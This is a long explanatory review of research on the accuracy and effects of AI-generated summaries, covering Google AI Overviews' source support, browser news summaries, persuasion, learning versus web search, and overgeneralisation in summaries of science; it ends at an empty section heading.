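A generally reliable site may not mention the claim it is cited for, so a respected name among the links is weak evidence that they support the text. Haofei Xu and colleagues report that source quality and source support were largely independent. They measured quality with a score from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings of news sites, on which Reuters gets 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. The pages cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all first-page results, although the top three results scored slightly higher than the Overviews.

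Source quality and the share of supported claims went together to some extent across subjects. The five categories with the highest share of supported claims, which included health and politics, were all among the six with the best-rated sources. Google may take more care over both on subjects where mistakes do more harm.

### Unsupported claims can be true

One Overview listed AXS as a seller of tickets for the 2026 Coachella music festival. None of the pages it cited mentioned AXS, so the claim was unsupported, though it may well have been true. A supported claim can also be false if the cited page is wrong.

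The AI start-up Oumi ran factual questions with known answers through Google to check whether its AI Overviews were right and whether their sources supported them. Oumi reports that about 91% of 1,609 Overviews contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. More than half of the Overviews with a right answer therefore made at least one claim that their sources did not back. The 91% figure covers only the answer to the question, not other facts in the Overview. According to Search Engine Land, it was 85% the previous October. Google called the test flawed because it did not reflect how people search, and TechSpot points out that Oumi's own AI tools may make errors.

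Haofei Xu's comparison can also be wrong, often in ways that make Overviews look worse than they are. The software did not collect text from social media and video sites, which accounted for 14% of the cited links. Of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 came from Overviews that cited at least one such site. If the missing posts and videos supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. It is very unlikely that they supported all of them, but they probably supported some.

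Weather forecasts caused a similar problem. The model marked only 48% of claims in the climate category as supported, largely because the forecasts had changed by the time the software saved the pages. An Overview that reported the temperature correctly could therefore be marked as unsupported a few hours later.

Some errors could also have escaped the check. Two annotators compared 100 Overviews with the lists of claims and found that the model had missed about a sixth of the facts. In the paper's own example, the Overview named four television channels that would broadcast the 2026 draft of American football players, but the list of claims includes only three. The model was better at applying the labels. The annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 labels they reviewed, including all 60 in the three unsupported categories. However, they worked from the same references as the model, so they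 could not have found support in a video that the software never collected.

The results may not apply to ordinary searches either. About half of the trending searches were about sport, and only 74 Overviews were about health. The pages supported 95% of claims in those 74 Overviews.

In the earlier example, opening the guide saved the homeowner time if the chance of an error was above 3.75%. The share of claims that a source contradicted (2.7%) is below this threshold, and the share without support (11.0%) is well above it. The share of false claims is probably between the two, so we can't tell from the audit whether she should check a single claim. The case for checking is stronger if she relies on a whole Overview with a dozen claims.

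### Browsers that summarise one article

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, reached a more favourable conclusion about a different kind of summary. They used Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, which can all summarise the page a reader has open, to summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets, ranging from left-leaning to right-leaning. A language model, GPT-5.5, then checked every sentence of the 41,331 summaries against the original article.

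| | AI Overviews | AI browsers |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Several web pages (median of eight) | One news article |
| What the model checked | Single claims | Sentences |
| Supported | 89.0% | 82.8% |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Not in the source | 7.0% | 14.7% |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | – |

Surprisingly, the study with the more favorable conclusion found less support. One reason may be that it checked whole sentences. A sentence with two claims fails if either is unsupported, so if each claim had an 89% chance of being supported, both would be supported only about 79% of the time. Another possible reason is that a claim in an Overview can be supported by any of several pages, while a claim in a browser summary can be supported only by one article.

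The researchers also judged their results against different expectations. Xia and colleagues compared theirs with earlier audits in which chatbots often made mistakes about the news, while Haofei Xu and colleagues compared theirs with Google's statement that Overviews generally don't hallucinate the way other language models might.

The table doesn't show how serious the errors were, but Xia and colleagues examined 880 sentences more closely and found that most problems were imprecise wording or added background. The added background tended to be true. Invented claims made up less than 1% of all sentences. The articles supported 88% of sentences in Edge's summaries and 77% in Chrome's.

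As with ScholarPhi, the reader of a browser summary already has the source open, so the software can't choose the wrong page. But an Overview can accurately summarize a page that answers a slightly different question and still pass a check for source support. Neither study measured what the summaries left out.

The browser summaries usually kept the slant of left-leaning and right-leaning articles, but they were more neutral than the original for about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. Summaries of neutral articles were neutral in 95% of cases. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles, compared with 34% of left-leaning ones.

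Labelling errors may explain part of the change. The language model that rated the slant agreed with human raters only 80% of the time, so it probably labelled some neutral articles as slanted. If it then correctly labelled their summaries as neutral, the summaries would wrongly appear to have removed a slant.

A summary can also misrepresent an article by softening its tone. The summaries toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it. Someone who reads a neutral summary of a furious editorial could get every fact right and still misjudge what the writer thinks. Xia and colleagues note that tone can convey how urgent or important an event is, but they did not test how the summaries affected readers.

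### How one-sided summaries change attitudes

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on readers in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, a preregistered experiment with 2,004 American adults. Each participant saw a made-up results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order. Four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral.

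For four in five participants, the page also included an AI summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle. GPT-4o had written it from the twelve results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary therefore contained only information already on the page. After looking at the page, participants rated how good or bad the product or practice was and how likely they were to use it, and said whether they supported a policy to restrict it.

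The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people towards its own stance, compared with people who saw no summary. All the scales had six points.

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points (*d* = 0.25) | 0.40 points (*d* = 0.27) |
| Intention to use | 0.15 points (*d* = 0.09, not significant) | 0.35 points (*d* = 0.21) |
| Policy view | 0.06 points (*d* = 0.04, not significant) | 0.34 points (*d* = 0.23) |

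These effects are modest, but people shown a summary of benefits ended up 0.77 points more favourable, on average, than people shown a summary of harms, even though both groups had the same twelve results. The effect may be larger among people who read the summary. The researchers asked only those who had noticed and read it to rate its usefulness, and about a quarter of the people shown a summary gave no rating.

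Yiwei Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries influenced all three outcomes, but their main tests combined summaries of benefits with warnings. Tested separately, summaries of benefits significantly changed only attitudes. The difference between the two kinds was not significant, so this doesn't establish that warnings are more persuasive.

Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top had a small effect on attitudes and no significant effect on intentions or policy views. The researchers chose the position at random, whereas Agarwal and Sen had to accept Google's placement of each Overview. But the links in the randomized experiment did not work, so it can't show whether position affects clicks.

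Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who were unfamiliar with the topic or who trusted AI. However, the researchers asked about familiarity and trust after participants had seen the page, so a persuasive summary could itself have made someone feel better informed or more trusting.

The effect may have little to do with AI. A one-sided paragraph by a human editor might have been just as persuasive, but the experiment did not test one. The researchers also made the summaries one-sided on purpose, and an ordinary Overview that gave both benefits and harms would presumably change readers' views less.

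### Product reviews that became more positive

A summary can also change the overall tone of its source when nobody asked for that. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise product reviews and media interviews. Another model classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the classification changed in 26.4% of cases.

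Not every change was a distortion. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), includes a review of a Samsung tablet. The reviewer likes the apps and the customisable screens but is disappointed overall and is returning the tablet. The model classified the review as neutral and the summary, which ends with the return, as negative. A shopper might reasonably think the summary captured the reviewer's verdict better than the "neutral" label did.

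Some apparent changes may also be mistakes by the classifier, which matched reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time in a separate check. If its mistakes on a review and on its summary were unrelated, about 15% of pairs would seem to change even if none really did. The share of these false changes is probably lower, because a review that is hard to classify is likely to have a summary that is hard to classify too.

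The researchers then tested whether a change of tone affects what people buy. Alessa and colleagues explained in a reply to a reviewer that they used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or these summaries for products such as headsets and radios. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summary.

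According to the paper's abstract, people were "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. The significance test seems to have counted each person several times, as in the snippet experiment by Bink and colleagues, but a gap this wide is still unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap should be smaller for review summaries in general. In the earlier version of the paper, only about 4% of the summaries of Amazon reviews turned a neutral or negative review positive. If these raised purchases by 32 points and all the others had no effect, the average increase would be 1.3 points. The actual average may be lower still, because the most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. The models were also small or old, including GPT-3.5, so current ones may change the sentiment of reviews less often.

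News coverage of the study introduced another error. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the models hallucinated 60% of the time when people asked about the reviews, but that figure comes from a separate test in which the models judged whether news stories were true.

### Persuasion and overconfidence

Neither experiment measured whether people became overconfident. Participants rated raw milk or decided whether to buy a radio, but the researchers did not compare participants' confidence with their accuracy. Attitude ratings would be hard to use for that comparison, since no score on a scale from "bad" to "good" is the correct one for genetically modified food. Someone who becomes more wary of raw milk after reading about its dangers may be responding sensibly to evidence.

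The shoppers clearly made worse-informed decisions, but their confidence too could have been well calibrated. A shopper who knows exactly how often summaries mislead still can't tell which ones do without reading the original reviews.

Yiwei Xu's experiment is weak evidence that readers trust summaries too much. Participants trusted a summary of benefits about as much as a summary of harms, although each summary left out a third of the results on the same page. They may not have noticed the omission, or they may have noticed it and trusted the summary less than they would have trusted a balanced one. None of them saw a balanced summary, so the ratings don't show which explanation is right.

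## Learning from a summary compared with learning from links

Readers can learn less from a summary than from the pages it summarizes, even when the summary is accurate and balanced. Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun studied this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, published in October 2025 as *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. People who learned from a language model's summary later wrote less substantial advice than people who learned from web links. The summary group also said they had learned less, which fits poorly with the idea that summaries give people an illusion of understanding.

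### Advice for a friend

In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant one, then wrote the friend some advice (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*). They could search or ask questions for as long as they liked (Melumad, 2025, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*).

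Across the experiments, people who used summaries spent less time learning and less time writing. They put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was also shorter, contained fewer facts and was more similar to what others in their group wrote.

ChatGPT might simply have given people less varied information than Google did. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore allowed each of the 1,979 participants only one query and gave them all the same facts, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the third, both groups used Google to learn about leading a healthier life, but one group saw ordinary links and the other saw an AI Overview. In both experiments, the summary group still did worse.

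Even when both groups get the same facts, people who open several websites spend longer on the topic and may read a fact more than once. Melumad argues that this "friction" makes people learn, because they have to interpret the pages and combine the information themselves. The extra time could also have helped on its own, and an experiment would need to keep reading time equal to separate the two explanations.

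In one experiment, 1,501 readers who didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic found advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on links, and were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET, 2025). Length may explain some of this, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise readers' confidence even when they are no more accurate.

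Advice is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. A participant could learn a lot from ChatGPT and still write only three lines, either because the advice doesn't feel like her own or because she has no financial reason to write more. Hedrih points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and that the early experiments asked them to advise an imaginary friend. Later experiments found the same pattern with topics that mattered to the participants personally, but the objection about pay still applies.

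### ChatGPT with links

In another experiment, some participants used a version of ChatGPT that gave live web links alongside its answers. They still reported shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary Google. Roughly 800 people took part, and only about one in four clicked on any link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. Melumad argues that people had little motivation to dig deeper once they had a summary.

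The result is better evidence of whether people open links than of what they gain by opening them. Three-quarters of these people opened no links, so for them the tool was in effect an ordinary chatbot. Even if opening a link had eliminated the disadvantage for everyone who did so, the gap between the groups would have shrunk by only about a quarter. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, who was not involved, told Science News Explores that following the links would provide some of the benefits of a web search. He may well be right, but to test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to open the links or not.

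### Why summary readers said they had learned less

On the face of it, Melumad and Yun found that people learned shallowly and partly noticed it. A homeowner who reads an AI Overview and thinks "I didn't learn much from that", for example, has judged her own learning fairly well, and she may go on to read the installer's guide when the decision matters.

People who read summaries could still have been overconfident. Suppose people who read links rate their knowledge at 70 out of 100 and would score 60 on a test, while people who read a summary rate theirs at 60 and would score 40. The summary readers are less confident, but they overrate their knowledge by 20 points instead of 10. The experiments had no such test, so we can't tell whether summaries raised or lowered overconfidence.

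The timing of the question may also matter. According to Science News Explores, participants rated how much they had learned after writing their advice. Writing advice is much like the explanation step in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, after which people rated their own understanding lower. Someone who runs out of things to tell her friend after three sentences discovers how little she knows. People who read a summary and close the page never discover this. The participants who read summaries might have given higher ratings if they had been asked before writing.

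The studies also asked different questions. Fisher and colleagues asked people how well they could answer questions, and Ward asked them to predict a test score. Melumad and Yun asked people how much they had learned, meaning how much they thought their knowledge had grown. A person who reads that vegetables need sun and water may truthfully say she learned little and still think she knows plenty about gardening.

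The people who used Google may also have overestimated how much they learned, which could explain part of the gap in reported learning. Searching seems to inflate people's opinion of their own knowledge, while *Mind or Machine?* found no such effect from conversing with a digital agent. Overestimation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because readers who knew nothing about the two groups also preferred the searchers' advice.

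Melumad and Yun found the opposite of what processing fluency would predict, since the summary was the easier way to get an answer. Perhaps people judge whether a text is true by how easily it reads, but how much they have learned by how hard they worked. If so, the same summary could make a reader too sure of a claim and suitably modest about how well she understands the subject.

### What tests of comprehension found

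In *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025) tested comprehension directly. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 22 and kept 195 after excluding careless or unusually slow or fast participants. Each participant worked through five passages from the ACT, a college admission test, and answered ten multiple-choice questions on each without being able to look back. One passage came with no AI. For another, participants saw only a GPT-4 summary instead of the passage. The other three came with, respectively, an AI outline, a chatbot that answered questions, and a "Socratic" chatbot that asked questions.

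Etkin and colleagues concluded that AI tools help weaker readers and harm stronger ones. They reached this conclusion by grouping participants by their score on the passage without AI. They also tried grouping them by admission tests taken years earlier.

| Group | Score with the original passage | Score with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Divided by score on the original passage** | | |
| Stronger readers (124) | 82.5% | 66.5% |
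| Weaker readers (71) | 44.9% | 55.4% |
| **Divided by admission test** | | |
| Upper half (71) | 76.5% | 67.6% |
| Lower half (71) | 66.2% | 61.5% |
| Took no test (53) | 62.1% | 56.8% |

The first division exaggerates the contrast because it uses the same score both to sort people and as the baseline for measuring change. Some people do badly on a ten-question quiz through bad luck, and they will tend to do better on the next one whatever they read. This effect, called regression to the mean, could be large here. Across all participants, the question-answering chatbot left scores almost unchanged, at about 68% compared with 69% without AI, yet in the first division it appears to raise weaker readers' scores by 11 points and lower stronger readers' scores by 7.

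Grouping readers by their admission test scores avoids this problem. All three groups scored lower with the summary, although only the drop in the upper half was statistically significant. The average for all readers fell from about 69% to 62%. There is good evidence that skilled readers understood less from the summary, and little evidence that it helped anyone.

Some loss was almost inevitable, because the test's authors wrote the questions about details of the full passage. After the study, the researchers found nothing in the AI's output that resembled a hallucination. These readers understood the text less well but did not necessarily believe anything false about it. Nobody asked them to predict their scores, so they may have known that they understood less.

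Comparisons between a chatbot and a search engine are less discouraging. In *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024), 92 university students each spent one session with textbooks, one with Google and one with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), learning about the solar system, statistical sampling or databases. They studied for 40 minutes and had to write down their questions and answers as they went. Then they drew a map of the concepts they had learned and took a nine-question test.

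Students scored lower on the test after using books than after using Google or ChatGPT, and scores for Google and ChatGPT did not differ significantly. Their maps contained an average of 23.8 concepts after ChatGPT and 18.7 after books. When students retook the test two weeks later, with the questions in a different order, the gap between books and ChatGPT had narrowed, and scores for books and Google no longer differed significantly. The researchers credit books with better retention, but students may have forgotten less from the books because they had learned less to begin with. In the abstract, the researchers conclude that chatbots and search engines did not leave students worse off in the long term.

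ChatGPT may have had an advantage because the researchers used a GPT model to write the test questions, which could resemble what a chatbot tells a student. The design also kept students from stopping early, which is the easiest way to learn less from a chatbot. Melumad and Yun let people finish when they liked, and those with summaries finished sooner. In this study, everyone had to study for 40 minutes and take notes, and the researchers found no disadvantage for ChatGPT compared with Google. Both results would make sense if summaries reduce learning mainly by making people think they are done, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

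*Search or Chat?* (2026) adds some support. In this preregistered study, 194 people learned about debated topics with either a search engine or a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they gained or how critically they reasoned. The chatbot users spent more time with their tool than the search users did, whereas Melumad and Yun's chatbot users spent less. The study could have missed a modest difference, because an experiment with two equal groups of this size would miss a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations about one time in five.

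### Confidence and scores in the same study

*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Maryland, measured confidence and performance on the same scale, so it can show whether readers were overconfident. In the study, 273 students read six passages of about 900 words each. After each passage, they predicted their percentage score on a test about it. They then had five more minutes per passage. One group reread the text, another had the text and a ChatGPT study guide side by side, and a third had a guide with 20 blanks they could fill in by choosing from four options. The students then predicted their scores again and took the test.

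The guides did not improve scores. Klopukh found evidence that they made no difference, which is more informative than a result that merely fails to reach significance. The data were about 6 times as likely if the plain guide made no difference as if it did, and about 11 times as likely for the guide with blanks. Students still found both guides more enjoyable and engaging than rereading.

Students who filled in blanks were less overconfident than both other groups and better at predicting which passages they would do well on. They also did better on questions whose answers had been among the blanks. Students who can't fill in a blank discover a gap in their knowledge, much as people do when they write an explanation or try to answer trivia questions before looking up the answers.

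These students all had the original text, and Klopukh had edited the guides to include everything needed for the comprehension questions. The experiment therefore tests a good summary used alongside its source. It doesn't show how confident people would be after reading only an AI Overview that leaves things out.

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in English schools, in which 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two passages using a language model, their own notes or both. Three days later, pupils understood and remembered more of the passages they had taken notes on, with or without the model, than of those they had studied with the model alone. Yet most of them preferred the model to note-taking and considered it more helpful.

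This looks more like an illusion than anything Melumad and Yun found, but "helpful" can mean several things. Many pupils valued the model because it made difficult material more accessible and valued notes because they helped them remember, and they could have been right about both. The experiment also had no group that only read the passages, so it doesn't show that pupils learned less with the model than they would have from reading alone.

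*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a similar mismatch among undergraduates. Those who used ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement than those who used traditional study methods, but scored lower on a test.

### When AI helped people learn

Reviews that pool many studies (meta-analyses) generally favour AI. *The calculator analogy* summarises four from 2025, which associate language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. Klopukh notes that some studies in one such analysis had only nine participants per group. More seriously, Kreijkes and colleagues point out that several studies let students use the model during the assessment, so the scores partly measure the model's work.

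*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 randomised trials of personalised learning aids built on language models. On average, students' knowledge improved by about half a standard deviation. But the effect in a new trial would be expected to fall anywhere between a loss of 0.81 standard deviations and a gain of 1.88, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. The average is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effect of any particular tool, especially a search summary, which isn't designed for teaching.

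The type of tool mattered in the experiment by Etkin and colleagues. The Socratic chatbot appeared beside the full passage and asked participants questions about it. With this chatbot, participants with admission-test scores in the lower half improved from 66% to 72%, and those who had taken no admission test improved from 62% to 70%. The upper half did slightly worse, but not significantly.

Reyes reports a randomised experiment in which students who had used AI later showed learning gains. Students who used it to explain concepts gained more than those who had it generate text. The second group's work improved at first, but lost that advantage once the AI was gone. Students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. But in Melumad and Yun's experiments, people given summaries spent less time learning.

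## Plain-language summaries of research

A plain-language summary explains a study to people outside the field. Some journals ask scientists to write one, and language models can produce one from any paper. Most people can't judge the evidence for a medical claim, so they need to recognise when to ask someone who can. Experiments on ordinary science journalism suggest that easy-to-understand text makes them less inclined to ask.

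### The easiness effect in science journalism

In a 2017 experiment by Lisa Scharrer's team at the University of Münster, 73 people in Germany read about four imaginary friends with health problems. Each friend wanted to know whether a claim was true, for example that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. After each story, participants read a real article about research on the claim (Fradera, 2017, *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*). Two of the four articles came from publications for experts and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. The researchers reproduced the articles word for word but hid their sources.

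Participants found both kinds of article credible and were more inclined to believe the claim after reading either. But after reading the popular articles, they agreed with the claim more, felt surer that they understood the issue and were less likely to say they needed an expert. Researchers call this the easiness effect. The team suspected that a simplified account gives readers "the impression of having already obtained a fairly complete picture", according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*.

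Real articles differ in more than difficulty, and the popular ones may have made a stronger case. An earlier experiment by Scharrer's team avoided this problem by giving readers the same arguments in either technical terms or everyday words. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) recount in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* that readers of the easy version again agreed more, were more confident and felt less need for an expert. Later work found the effect even when the source was obviously not credible, so an easy AI summary might still affect readers who distrust AI.

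These results don't measure bias directly. People who read everyday words probably understood more, and people who read jargon may have wanted an expert just to explain the jargon. But understanding an argument is different from being able to judge whether it is right. Both groups read the same argument and lacked the same background, so the easier wording gave people little reason to trust their own judgment more.

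The effect also has limits. In the 2021 study, Scharrer and colleagues gave easy or difficult texts to students who strongly believed that humans cause climate change. Easy wording made a difference only when the text supported that belief. Being contradicted may remind people how little they know, much as jargon does.

### Summaries by GPT-4

The journal *PNAS* asks its authors for a short "significance statement" that people outside their field can follow. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, compared these statements with the abstracts of the same 34,584 papers and found the statements only slightly simpler. GPT-4, given the journal's instructions, wrote simpler statements for 800 papers. These averaged 17.6 on a readability scale where plain English scores about 60 to 70, compared with 12.9 for the authors' statements, so both were still very hard to read.

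Markowitz then ran two experiments with the pairs of statements that differed most in how many common words they used. The first had five pairs and 274 participants, and the second had 20 pairs and 250 participants. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate the scientist who had supposedly written each statement.

| The scientist seems | First experiment: GPT-4 | First experiment: authors | Second experiment: GPT-4 | Second experiment: authors |
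|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 4.72 | 4.47 | 4.81 | 4.73 (not significant) |
| Trustworthy | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.71 | 4.64 (not significant) |
| Intelligent | 5.00 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 5.24 |

The gain in trust mostly disappeared with the larger set of texts, but the small loss in perceived intelligence remained. In both experiments, people thought GPT-4's statements were more likely than the scientists' own to have been written by a human.

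The second experiment also tested comprehension. Scores on a multiple-choice question did not differ significantly, but people who had read GPT-4's version wrote more accurate summaries in their own words. Two language models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, graded the summaries without being told which version each person had read, but they may have given higher scores to summaries that repeated GPT-4's phrasing.

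People also felt that they understood GPT-4's version better, by about one point out of seven. The version they read explained 8.9% of the variation in felt understanding but only 2.8% in the grades for their written summaries. Felt understanding may have increased more than actual understanding. The second figure may also be smaller because grades for short written answers are a noisy measure.

A more serious problem with the test is that people could answer the question from either version. It measured whether they understood the summary, so nobody would have scored lower if GPT-4 had left out an important limitation of the study. Markowitz acknowledges that simplifying science could remove some nuance.

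*Not too long do read* (2025) found that very short summaries written by language models can be less readable than the original abstracts.

### How a limited result becomes a general claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined what models leave out. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models and looked for three changes:

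- The original describes particular people or quantities, and the summary describes a whole category.
- The original reports a result in the past tense, and the summary puts it in the present.
- The original describes a finding, and the summary recommends an action.

In one abstract about women who had had diabetes during pregnancy, keeping more of the measured risk factors at a healthy level "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The change from past to present tense extends a result about the women in the study to all such women. The summary also replaces the measured factors with any healthy choice, and an association with a cause. Women who exercise, for example, may also differ from other women in income or medical care, which could explain the association. Peters and Chin-Yee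 counted this example because of its tense, but the change from association to cause seems more serious.

Other changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are milder. One abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and the summary put this in the present tense, which many people would call ordinary English. The researchers judged only whether the original had made the broader claims, not whether those claims were justified.

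Of 100 medical journal abstracts, 20 already contained a general conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one.

| Model | Asked for a summary | Also told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

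Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but the evidence for Claude 3.7 is weak. It produced 40 general conclusions, just short of a significant difference, while ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 and just crossed the threshold.

Scientists had already drawn a general conclusion in 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, which left the models little room to add one. But specialists who summarised medical articles for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch* did not broaden them significantly. Compared with these specialists, the models were "nearly five times more likely" to generalise, according to the paper's abstract. That figure is a ratio of odds, so the difference in frequency is smaller than it sounds. For example, if 30% of the specialists' summaries contained a general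 conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would.

The newest models in this study date from early 2025. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested later ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on science news and several other kinds of text. Human raters found summaries by people more informative and more faithful to the source, but GPT's and Claude's more coherent. The study did not count overgeneralisations, so it can't show whether they have become less common. But if text that is easier to read makes readers more confident, summaries that are more coherent but less faithful could make them more confident in errors.

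Readers may also broaden a claim themselves. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate research conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople thought such sentences applied more broadly, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings. Even if a summary copies a scientist's sentence exactly, lay readers could therefore interpret it more broadly than other scientists would.

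### Summaries written for one reader

A language model can also adapt a summary to its reader. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this with 50 Americans who had no medical training. Each read summaries of six reviews of medical evidence published by the organisation Cochrane. For the first three reviews, the summary was in plain language and written by the review's author or editor. For the other three, participants put at least three questions to a chatbot based on GPT-5.2, which then wrote them a summary based on the conversation.

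Participants averaged 9.83 out of 12 on comprehension questions with the chatbot and its summaries, compared with 9.03 with the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 participants, 27 did better with the chatbot and 13 did worse.

Personalisation may not be the reason. The experts' summaries always came first, so participants had more practice by the time they reached the chatbot. They had also discussed each review before reading about it, and the chatbot's summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398. A third group given an ordinary AI summary, with the order randomised, would have helped separate these explanations.

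Participants rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities, including simplicity and faithfulness to the research. But people who gave higher ratings did not score higher on the questions. The correlations were no stronger than 0.08, although a sample of 50 could miss a modest relationship. People who said they knew a topic well scored slightly lower. Chan and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, but the researchers did not measure confidence, and the link between familiarity and scores was one of many they tested.

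The conversations seem to have misled a few people. One participant read a review that found childcare programmes had little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, and the participant then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions. Another participant asked about medicines, and the chatbot said they were recommended for children over two. A test question was about safety concerns for younger children, but the participant picked the older group. However, the five people whose scores fell by more than a point had averaged 11 out of 12 beforehand, so some of their scores would probably have fallen anyway.

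To measure the costs of personalisation, the researchers had five models write further summaries with and without information about the reader. These are the results for GPT-5.2, on scales from 0 to 1:

| | Not personalised | With the reader's survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's questions covered | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Faithful to the source | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Added explanations supported by other research | 0.64 | 0.51 |

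The summaries answered more of what readers wanted to know but contained more unsupported explanations. Some of those explanations may be true, since the software compared each one with only five extracts from a medical database, and GPT-5.2 itself judged whether they matched. When Qwen3-4B, a small model, received the same information written as a first-person life story, GPT-5.2 judged that 6.5% of the resulting summaries reinforced a bias about a protected group. GPT-5.2 found no such cases in its own summaries, but medical experts agreed with its judgments about bias only 60% of the time.

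### Can experts tell who wrote an abstract?

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to judge abstracts in their own field. Each of 150 papers had three versions of its abstract. The scientists wrote the first, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, edited that original to make the second and wrote the third from the full paper. The papers predated ChatGPT, so the originals were very unlikely to contain AI text. About half the participants knew who had written each abstract, and the others had to guess.

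The guessers were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), about the rate expected by chance. They recognised only three of the 33 abstracts the model had written itself, although they reported moderate confidence in their guesses. One participant attributed one of these abstracts to "a well educated researcher".

Participants also rated how much they trusted each abstract, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Abstract | Author hidden | Author disclosed |
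|---|---|---|
| Written by scientists | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust even in abstracts written entirely by the model. But the two figures for those abstracts are almost identical. Only one differs significantly from zero, which doesn't show that they differ from each other. Disclosure may have raised trust in the other two kinds of abstract, perhaps because people stopped looking for signs of AI and paid attention to the content.

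According to the paper's abstract, people also preferred the edited versions. When participants saw all three versions together, 55% of those who knew who had written each one chose the edited version. Among those who had to guess, the share works out at about 34%, close to the one third expected by chance. People may therefore like the idea of a scientist working with AI more than they like the text.

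Participants chose the version they had just examined in detail only 22% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Close reading may have exposed faults that they didn't look for in the other two. They never saw the papers, so they could not have noticed if a version left out a limitation of the research, and the study can't show whether they trusted any version too much.

### Does clarity require dropping the limits?

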